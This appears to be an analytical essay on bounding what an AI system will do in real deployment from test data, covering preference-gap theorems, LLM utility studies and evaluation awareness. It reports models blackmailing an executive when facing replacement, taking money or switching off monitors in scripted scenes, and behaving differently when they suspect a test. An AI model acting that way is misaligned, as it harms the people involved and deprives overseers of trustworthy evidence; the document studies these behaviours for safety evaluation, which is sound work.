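### The preference gap

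The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility, by the AI's own estimate. For B over A, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the first model and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 under the second. In general, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

An observer can rule out a decision if every world model that fits the data makes some alternative better. An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if she can rule out at least one of its decisions, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when the AI has only two options, but if it has fifty and one is dangerous, ruling out that one may be all she needs.

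The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the new environment fixes some quantity at a particular value. If the AI has no further information about the individual case, the lowest possible gap for B over A is

p_B × r_B − (p_A × r_A + 1 − p_A)

where p_A is the share of training cases under decision A in which the new condition already held, and r_A is the average utility in those cases. The symbols for B have the same meaning. The first term is the worst the AI could expect from B, and the bracket is the best it could expect from A. If the result is above zero, the observer can rule out A.

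The new condition in the medical example is a reading of 1, which 40% of patients had under either treatment. All of these patients recovered on B and half recovered on A:

- lowest gap for B over A: 0.4 × 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = −0.4
- lowest gap for A over B: 0.4 × 0.5 − (0.4 × 1 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment or say which one the AI will choose. She has still narrowed the gap for B over A to between −0.4 and 0.8, from between −1 and 1. The bounds are sharp because, for any such data, Bellot and colleagues construct a world model that fits the data and reaches the lower bound.

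### Rare and unprecedented conditions

The formula's result can be above zero only if p_A and p_B add up to more than 1, which matters a good deal for rare conditions. If the condition is equally common under both decisions, as in the medical example, it must have held in more than half of the training cases for the observer to rule anything out. Even that is not always enough, since with recovery rates of 100% and 50%, more than two thirds of the patients would have needed a reading of 1.

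As the condition becomes rarer, the bounds approach the logical limits. If the recovery rates stay the same and p is the share of patients with a reading of 1, the lowest gap is 1.5p − 1 for B over A and 0.5p − 1 for A over B. These are −0.85 and −0.95 when p is 10%, and −0.985 and −0.995 when p is 1%. As p goes to zero, both go to −1, and the observer can learn nothing from the data about which treatment the AI would prefer.

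Strictly, the theorem does not cover probabilities of zero, because Bellot and colleagues assume that every combination of values has a positive probability in the data. This assumption also excludes an AI that always makes the same decision in a given situation. Their own example violates it, because no patient with a reading of 1 fails to recover on B. But worst-case reasoning gives the same answer when the probability is zero, as it did for the wilderness camp.

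The developer with 10,000 test tasks is also at zero, because none of them contained a real opportunity. If she relied on the theorem alone, she could not rule out that the model would take real opportunities until they made up more than half of its training. That requirement is far too demanding for some purposes, because the theorem concerns an environment that imposes the condition on every case, including cases quite unlike those in which it used to arise. If real opportunities had come up in 1% of training tasks, and future ones were of the same sort, she could look at what the model did in that 1%.

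### Several training environments

The second theorem covers an AI grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the quantities that the new environment will fix. An observer with data from these environments can calculate a lower bound on the gap from each one, or combine evidence on one decision from one environment with evidence on the other decision from another. All these bounds hold at once, so she keeps the highest. Economists do the same when they intersect the regions for the patients of different clinicians.

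Suppose a new clinic will give everyone the blood pressure drug and put everyone on a diet. In the ordinary training data, 80% of patients have a reading of 1 and 30% follow the diet, independently of each other, so both conditions hold for 24%. Among those patients, 90% recover on B and 20% on A. The lowest possible gap for B over A is then 0.24 × 0.9 − (0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76), or −0.59. Now suppose the AI also trained in a clinic where everyone followed the diet, and the rates for patients with a reading of 1 were the same there. The share with both conditions rises to 80%, and the lowest possible gap becomes 0.8 × 0.9 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.36, so the observer can rule out A.

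Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds from several such environments are never wider than those from the original one alone. But more variety, such as new kinds of scripted scenes, helps only if it brings training closer to the new environment. If neither clinic had ever recorded a reading of 1, the bound would have stayed at −1, even after adding more clinics of the same kind.

### Unspecified changes

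In the examples so far, everyone knows exactly what the new environment changes. Suppose instead that the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure is different there. The third theorem implies that the observer can then rule out nothing, whatever the training data were. The gap between any two decisions could be anything from −1 to 1.

This result is worse than the one for the new drug, because the drug left some patients as they were, whereas an unspecified change might reverse every patient's reading. The training data don't show what would happen to any patient with the opposite reading, so an AI that expected such a reversal could believe that everyone would recover on A and nobody on B, or the other way round.

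A little information about the change can tighten the bounds. If the AI and the observer both know that 90% of patients in the new place have a reading of 1, the lowest gap among those patients is −0.55 for B over A but remains −1 for A over B. If they know that all patients there have a reading of 1, the bounds return to −0.4 and −0.8. This fourth result is not sharp, so an AI may be more predictable than these bounds imply.

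Bellot and colleagues use the same method to bound what an AI believes about the fairness and harm of its decisions. The data can never show whether it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because the range of possible differences is always 1 wide and always includes zero. Their bound on harm can't be right as printed, because if both treatments cured everyone, it would imply that choosing one over the other harmed every patient. The share who would recover on A but not on B is at most the smaller of A's recovery rate and B's failure rate, and at least A's recovery rate minus B's. In the medical example, that gives 0% to 40%. The error does not affect the bounds on the preference gap.

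### Weakening the assumptions

Grounding requires the AI's beliefs about its training environment to be exactly right, which no real system achieves. Bellot and colleagues therefore let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so its probability for any event is off by at most 10 percentage points. They tried random distributions within this limit and found that the lowest gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI can be off by up to 0.1 for each treatment separately, the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9.

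A real AI may also fail to choose the best option when the difference is small. To allow for this, the observer can require the lowest gap to exceed a threshold λ instead of zero. In the example of the two clinics, the lowest gap was 0.36, so she can rule out A as long as the AI reliably chooses the better option when the difference is at least 0.36. This makes 0.36 the breakdown point of her conclusion.

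The assumption that the observer can record the AI's utility is more doubtful. Training rewards the AI for measured recoveries, but the AI may have learned to pursue something else that usually accompanied them. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the gap is unrestricted. Bellot and colleagues assume that when a patient with a reading of 1 recovers, the AI also counts the case as a success with probability at least α. The lowest gaps are then 0.4α − 1 for B over A and 0.2α − 1 for A over B. At α = 0.9 these are −0.64 and −0.82, and at α = 0 both are −1.

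They present this as a sign that bounds could remain informative when an AI's goal differs from the measured one. The range does shrink, but the formula has a weakness they do not mention. Each bound is a product of two numbers no greater than 1, minus 1, so it can never be above zero. Under this assumption the observer could not rule out any decision, even with α at 1 and perfect data, because α limits how often the AI is indifferent to a recovery but not how often it is pleased by something the developers would call a failure. If the observer also assumed that the AI counts at most 10% of the failures as successes, the first bound would improve from −0.64 to −0.46, and with more favourable data it could become positive. For a developer who worries that a model values money or freedom from oversight, the assumption about failures is the one that needs support.

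Other assumptions narrow the bounds. Suppose that patients with a reading of 1 are otherwise like the rest, so that the new drug would make everyone respond as those patients did. This is the medical counterpart of missing at random. The gap for B over A would then be exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues work out a weaker version, in which this similarity holds only among patients who share some recorded trait. In either version, the assumption must be part of the AI's world model as well as true of the patients. Bellot and colleagues suggest that someone could tell the AI about it.

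### Evidence that capable agents have world models

All of this assumes that the AI has a world model, at least in the sense that a world model explains its behaviour. Two mathematical results from the same group at DeepMind suggest that a sufficiently capable agent must have one.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that still does well when someone changes its environment in many different ways. They prove that, for almost all environments, an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal model from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall.

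The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a patient has a disease, and an experimenter tells it that she has infected a random share of the patients. If it switches from "healthy" to "ill" when she has infected 37.5% of them, it is acting as if 20% of the others were already ill, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Enough of these switching points determine the whole model. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as prediction, so it does not apply to an agent that moves money into its own account or switches off a monitor.

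Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that do act on their environment. Their agent pursues goals that consist of up to n steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can ask it to choose between two incompatible goals: to repeat an action 50 times and get a certain result at most k times, or to get it more than k times. If it prefers "more than k" up to k = 14 and "at most k" from 15 on, it is acting as if the result had a probability of about 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine the probability P of every such result to within

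√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that handles goals of 51 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points for a result with a probability of 50%. For a result with a probability of 1%, the error is at most 2.1 points, about twice the probability itself, so the agent might treat the result as impossible or as about three times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn about rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have a world model.

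No real agent would meet the conditions, but the result seems to hold despite some violations. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The theorem of 2025 also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Two papers from early 2026 relax both conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent that randomises must still learn about its environment if δ is below one half. His result also requires competence at far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over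 a set of goals. He finds that an agent with a limited view of its environment must keep a memory that separates the situations its goals require it to tell apart, but that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

These results are good support for something close to grounding. If an agent does well at varied, long tasks in its training environment, its policy must reflect, at least roughly, what its actions do there. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses that information to plan.

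They are much weaker support for predictions about a new environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous quantities causes the other. The two medical world models differ on this kind of question, because they disagree about how a patient's blood pressure affects his recovery. The 2024 theorem would settle that question, but only for an agent already known to do well when someone changes patients' blood pressure. An observer who could assume that much would hardly need bounds, because she could run a trial of the new drug, find that B is better and predict that the AI would choose B.

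### When the premises fail

Bellot and colleagues list several other limitations. Their causal models have no feedback loops, but an AI that trades in a market or talks to the same person for months affects the conditions it will face later. The bounds also don't account for sampling error. They don't use a language model's statements about what it would do, since those may not match its actions. And an AI might not maximise expected utility. For example, developers might train it never to take certain actions, however much it could gain from them.

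These failures threaten some results more than others. A conclusion that an AI will not make some decision may be wrong if any of its premises is false. The conclusion that an observer cannot rule a decision out is safer, because removing an assumption can only add to the world models that fit the data. A developer who doubts grounding, or doubts that she has measured the AI's real goal, therefore cannot get from −1 to a narrower range by dropping that assumption. She would need a different assumption in its place, such as that the AI follows a rule against taking money whether or not the money is real, and evidence for it.

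## Whether an AI system has valuations to bound

Bellot and colleagues could bound an AI's preference gap because they assumed that it chose as if it maximised expected utility. The developer with 10,000 test tasks can't simply assume this about her model. Before bounding how much it values money or freedom from oversight, she has to decide which quantity she means and check whether the model's choices are consistent enough for that quantity to exist.

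### Take-up rates and exchange rates

The take-up rate is a share, so it always lies between 0 and 1. An *exchange rate* is how much task success a system would give up for a given amount of resources or autonomy. If a model would accept a fall of up to 20 percentage points in its chance of completing a task in return for $1,000, its exchange rate for $1,000 is 0.2 tasks. Exchange rates have no logical upper limit, because a system might give up one task or a million for control of its own account.

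Suppose that taking $1,000 would lower the model's chance of completing its current task by c, and that the model expects its operators to notice and reverse the transfer with probability q. If v is its exchange rate and it always picks the option it values more, it takes the money when

(1 − q) × v > c

Let c be 0.2. If the model takes the money, v must be above 0.2, whatever q is. If it refuses, v is at most 0.2 when it is sure nobody will notice, at most 2 when it thinks there is a 90% chance somebody will, and at most 20 when it thinks the chance is 99%. A developer who assumes nothing about q therefore can't put an upper limit on v, however many times the model refuses.

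One take-up rate also fits very different models. If a deployed model takes 2% of its real opportunities, any row of this table could describe it:

| Exchange rate for $1,000 | When the model takes the money |
|---|---|
| 0.01 tasks | When doing so hardly affects the task, which is true of 2% of opportunities |
| 50 tasks | When it sees a chance of escaping notice, which is true of 2% of opportunities |
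| Zero, unless money helps with the task | When it needs to buy computing time to finish, which happens in 2% of cases |
| None, because it has no stable preferences | When it misreads its instructions, which happens in 2% of cases |

If monitoring lapsed, the model that values $1,000 at 50 tasks would start taking nearly everything. Making computing time free would stop the model that buys it but would not change the others' behavior.

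The model that buys computing time values money as a means. A model that valued money as an end would want it even if it could never spend it. Both might take money whenever it would help with a task, so to tell them apart, the developer would need to see what they do with money they can't use, such as a payment that arrives after the model's last task.

### Preferences in forced choices

An exchange rate exists only if choices reflect stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and required each model to say which of two it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because some models favour one letter.

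They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome fluctuates around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities fitted to larger models also predicted more of their held-out choices. When larger models answered open-ended questions, they more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, and the largest did so over 60% of the time.

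Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power gained without coercion, while most of the larger ones disliked coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences.

To test whether models value some situations as means to others, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations leads to one of two endings with stated probabilities. If a model values a starting situation only as a means, the utility it assigns to that situation should equal the average utility of the endings, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models' utilities came closer to this average, except when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made promotion less likely. Models therefore seem to value some situations for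 what they lead to, but this does not establish whether they value money that way.

The best-known result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N units of a good is a × ln(N) + b. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. Suppose a model chooses to save people in one country over an equal number in another 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.23 in b when the variances of the two utilities add up to 1. The exchange rate is then about 10 if a is 0.1, and about 100 if a is 0.05. A weak preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices.

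### Changing the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. In a separate test of five leading models, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

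Mazeika and colleagues had checked GPT-4o and its smaller version for this kind of sensitivity. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long stretches of software text. The utilities hardly changed. But each variation still forced a choice, so this result is compatible with the finding that the ranking disappears when the model may decline to rank.

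GPT-4o might be indifferent, and the forced choice might turn some trivial association into a ranking. It might have a weak preference that a neutral option conceals, or training might have taught it to declare all lives equal whenever a question permits that answer. The two sets of answers are compatible with all three explanations. As with Manski's indifferent passengers, a forced choice of x over y shows at most that the chooser values x no less than y.

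Mazeika and colleagues allowed for one form of indifference, in which some models pick "A" whichever outcome it labels. Averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate. Averaging can't detect indifference in a model that consistently leans towards one outcome only because it has to choose.

### Results from newer models

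Tests on newer models have mostly found that their forced choices are consistent too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

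An exchange rate requires a consistent ranking of a fixed list and preferences that respond sensibly to amounts. Models do much worse at the second. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. This standard is harsh, since a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Without step-by-step reasoning, three GPT-5.4 models met it in only 25% to 54% of comparisons. With reasoning, the range was 58% to 74%, and the full model did worse than the smaller "mini" version.

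*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that numerical judgements from six models could not all come from one utility function measured in dollars. The inconsistencies sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher. The test assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, which may explain some of the inconsistencies.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving lives in a particular country. AI judges who could not see the promised outcome then compared the texts. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because texts written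 after a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time. Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, and none of the prizes benefited the model itself. Still, the result is poor support for using forced choices to infer an exchange rate between outcomes and task success.

Wang and colleagues describe a more direct attempt by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in which models played a game for points and the highest score came with a penalty such as shutdown. The models had to trade off task success against autonomy, but only within a game.

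### When choices contradict each other

Suppose the developer's model is sure nobody will notice. It takes $1,000 when this lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points, refuses at 20 and takes it again at 30. Its exchange rate would have to be above 0.1, at most 0.2 and above 0.3, which is impossible. These choices refute the assumption that the model follows exact, stable preferences, so the developer has to weaken it.

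She could assume that at most one of the three choices was a mistake. If the mistake was taking the money at 30 points, the exchange rate is between 0.1 and 0.2. If it was the refusal, the rate is above 0.3. The first choice can't be the only mistake, because the other two conflict with each other. The identification region then has two pieces, one with no upper limit. If she allows for two mistakes, every exchange rate is consistent with her assumption.

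Random utility models such as Mazeika's do this more systematically, but data can refute some of them as well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition that holds for any single ranking with independent noise of the same kind for every outcome. Under this condition, a language model that chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. All the language models tested violated the condition on every dataset, by more than chance would explain.

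The Thurstonian model is in principle an exception to this result, because it lets some utilities fluctuate more than others. Suppose the average utilities of x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 3.875, 0.125 and 0.125. The model then predicts that x is chosen over y 69% of the time and y over z 98% of the time, but x over z only 84% of the time, which violates the condition even though the ranking of the averages is fixed.

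A weaker assumption is that a model draws on several rankings. Suppose it ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst in a third of its answers, y, z, x in another third and z, x, y in the rest. It will choose x over y two thirds of the time, and will choose y over z and z over x equally often. These choices look like a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Such a model resembles the railway's passengers, who ranked the trains differently from one another. An analyst could bound the share of the model's choices that come from rankings with money near the top, but no single exchange rate would describe the model.

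### The same behaviour from different goals

Even perfectly consistent choices would not determine the model's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and the planner includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

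Even if the developer knew that her model would refuse every real offer, several explanations would remain possible. The model might dislike taking money and choose well, love money and reliably choose the worst option by its own standards, or have no goals and follow fixed habits. More observations couldn't distinguish these explanations, since she would already know the whole policy.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A few extra lines of code turn any policy into a trivial explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, so these trivial pairs are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so "likes money and chooses well" is about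 as simple as "hates money and chooses badly". A realistic account would have to specify each of the agent's biases, which probably makes it longer.

That last step is a conjecture about humans, and it may be weaker for language models. The rankings also depend on the choice of language, as other judgements of simplicity do. But the basic result doesn't depend on the conjecture or the rankings, because it assumes nothing about simplicity.

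Most people would rightly doubt that a model that completes its tasks is trying to fail at them. But their doubt rests on an assumption about planners, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption* because observation alone cannot supply it. More ordinary cases are harder to resolve. A model that badly wants money but overestimates the risk of being caught refuses the same offers as one that judges the risk correctly and hardly cares about money. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence about how the model reaches its decisions.

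### Agents that discount the future

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, assume a much better-informed observer, who knows how the agent plans, how random its choices are and how it discounts future rewards. Most research assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ for some number γ no greater than 1. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight is 1/(1 + kt), fits human behaviour better, but only exponential discounting guarantees that preferences stay the same as time passes.

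In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, and k is 1. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so the agent prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so it would rather go home. What it would give up for the benefits therefore depends on when it is asked. The agent might stick to its original plan, join and never exercise, or foresee that it wouldn't exercise and not join.

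Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on such an agent can leave its reward function too ambiguous to show what an agent with the same goals but a different discount function should do. Suppose an agent gives the next step half the weight of the present one. A plan is worth 1 to it if the rewards are −1 now and 4 next, and also if they are −2 now and 6 next. If nothing remains to be decided after the first step, we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which rewards it has. But an agent that gave the next step a weight of 0.3 would accept the plan with the first rewards, when it is worth 0.2, and reject it with the second, when it is worth −0.2. This ambiguity arises in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, if the two agents weight the next step differently.

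Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one did not, and the hyperbolic fit was better in more capable models. In their theorems, Skalse and Abate also count planning only a few steps ahead as discounting. A developer who inferred a model's valuations from its behaviour might therefore mispredict the behaviour of a successor that has the same goals but plans further ahead.

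### The case for the take-up rate

The developer needs the fewest assumptions to bound the take-up rate, because this rate describes what a model does and not why. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the model's policy but nothing about its goals, could calculate the rate exactly for any given set of opportunities. The rate exists even if the model's choices form cycles, change with the wording or are random. Because it lies between 0 and 1, the developer can calculate worst-case bounds once she has seen what the model does in a known share of real opportunities. She also needs clear definitions of an opportunity and of taking one, and accurate records.

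To bound an exchange rate, she would need all of this, and she would also need the model to have stable preferences and an account of what it expects to happen. Even then, only refusals would give her an upper limit, and only if she could bound the probability the model assigns to being caught. To learn whether the model values money as an end, she would also have to know how it behaves when money is useless.

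A take-up rate holds only for a particular mix of opportunities. Suppose a model takes 1% of small sums and 40% of large ones. If 5% of its opportunities involve large sums, its take-up rate is about 3%. If that share rises to half, the rate becomes 20.5%, although the model has not changed. To deal with this, the developer can bound the rate separately for each size of offer, which requires no assumption about preferences. For sums larger than any the model has been offered, the range is again 0% to 100%, and a reliable exchange rate would be useful if she could get one.

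## Assumptions that link tests to real opportunities

The developer's model took the money or switched off the monitor in 80 of 4,000 scripted scenes, or 2% of them. She wants to know its take-up rate in real opportunities, but has never observed one. She can try the kinds of assumption that the city made about its silent residents:

| Assumption about the take-up rate in real opportunities | Range |
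|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| No lower than in tests | 2% to 100% |
| No higher than in tests | 0% to 2% |
| Within 10 percentage points of the rate in tests | 0% to 12% |
| No lower, and within 10 points | 2% to 12% |
| The same | 2% |

In the tram survey, a 10-point difference between residents who answered and those who didn't moved the result by only 2 points, because four fifths of the residents had answered. The developer's data include no real opportunities, so each point of difference between tests and real opportunities moves her result by a full point.

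Suppose she wants to claim that the real rate is below 5%. This claim has a breakdown point of 3 points, because it fails once the real rate can be 3 points higher than the test rate. Assuming that the real rate is at least as high as the test rate doesn't help her, because this raises only the lower end of the range. She needs a reason to think that the real rate is less than 3 points above the test rate. She can't get this reason from her scripts, because no result from them could contradict any assumption in the table.

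### Different mixes of offers

The two rates could differ even if the model never noticed a test. Suppose half the scripts put the model under pressure, for example by threatening to replace it. The model takes 4% of the offers in those scripts and none in the rest, so its overall rate in the tests is 2%. If only 5% of real opportunities involve such pressure, and the model treats each kind of offer as it did in the tests, its real take-up rate is 0.2%.

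Pressure can greatly affect how often a model misbehaves. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they could blackmail an executive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs when it faced replacement and had a goal that clashed with the company's. The rate was 86% with the threat of replacement alone and zero with neither. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the scenes to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave. A developer who chose her scripts this way should expect a lower rate in ordinary use, whatever the model believes about the scripts.

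She can deal with this by bounding the rate separately for each kind of offer, as she could for small and large sums. She still has to ask whether the model would take a given offer equally often if it were real. That would be easy to believe if the model couldn't tell tests from reality, or if it could but behaved the same way in both.

### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Capable models have it to some degree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model correctly identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

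Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and newer models often do so more than their predecessors. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model did this more often after further training. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model did so more often than its recent predecessors, although one set of audits showed the opposite. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

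These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can notice without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that outsiders often see only part of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, found clear signs of awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but in only 2.6% of the summaries.

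The measurements also depend on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use. The choice of model used to produce the ordinary transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in the results and could change which models ranked highest. Questions that worked well for detecting awareness in one model did little better than chance in others.

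### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still satisfy the sameness assumption, provided it behaved as it would in real use. Anthropic looked for a difference in behaviour by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs of the blackmail scene, its answer was real use in 21.4% of runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. Its answer was an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs it gave no definite answer.

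The gap of nearly 49 points is weaker evidence against sameness than it looks, because nobody randomly assigned the model's belief about whether the scene was real, just as nobody randomly assigned Utah's offenders to residential treatment. Reasoning that was already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to describe the scene as real, and reasoning that had settled on refusing might have included a test as a further reason.

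Worst-case bounds show how much the comparison depends on how the runs were sorted. If the model had said "real" in all 500 runs, the blackmail rate would have been at least 0.551 × 0.214, or 11.8%, and at most 90.4%. If it had said "evaluation" every time, the rate would have been between 4.2% and 39.4%. Saying "real" instead of "evaluation" could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 28 percentage points or raised it by as much as 86. All 500 runs were tests, so the comparison concerns what the model said about its situation, which Anthropic warns may differ from what drove its behaviour.

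The instruction seems to have had a large effect. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether it also had a conflicting goal. With it, the overall rate was at most 30%, even counting every uncommitted run as blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models may ordinarily assume a scene is real and not consider whether it is unless asked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this, since removing instructions to reflect from the prompt eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. If Anthropic is right, a developer learns more from scripts that never prompt the model to consider whether the scene is real.

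Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by *steering*, or altering a model's internal activity while it runs, because they then choose the runs in which to suppress awareness. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the scenes designed to tempt it. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that suppressing awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects otherwise. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's caution that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, real attempts at misuse would also make it suspicious, and suppressing that suspicion in tests would make the model look worse than it is. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of awareness but judged that they had only modest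 effects on behaviour.

Other studies found little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers hardly changed. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and deleting the remark need not delete the recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% under different beliefs about their situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in experiments on 37 open models, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model that is good at spotting tests therefore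 does not necessarily behave differently in them.

Exact sameness is extremely unlikely, for the same reason that the tram planner gave almost no probability to an exact match between silent residents and respondents. Approximate sameness is plausible for some models and some kinds of behaviour, but the developer can't infer it from studies of other models, because the results vary so much between models.

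### Using the scenes that the model believed

A more defensible assumption than sameness is that the model treats real opportunities like the scripted ones it believed were real. Let b be the share of the 4,000 scenes that it believed. All 80 takings could have occurred in those scenes, so its take-up rate in them is at most

0.02 / b

The rate among scenes the model believed could be as high as 4% if it believed half of them, 8% if it believed a quarter, and 100% if it believed only 2%. In the last case, the model might have taken every offer it thought was real and refused all the others. The claim "below 5%" holds if the model believed more than 40% of the scenes.

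The developer therefore needs a lower limit on b, but the usual measurements give only an upper limit. If the model remarked on a test in 10% of the scenes, it believed at most 90% of them. It might have believed only 5% and suspected a test in the other 85% without saying so. To find a lower limit, she would need evidence that the model did not suspect a test in scenes where it said nothing.

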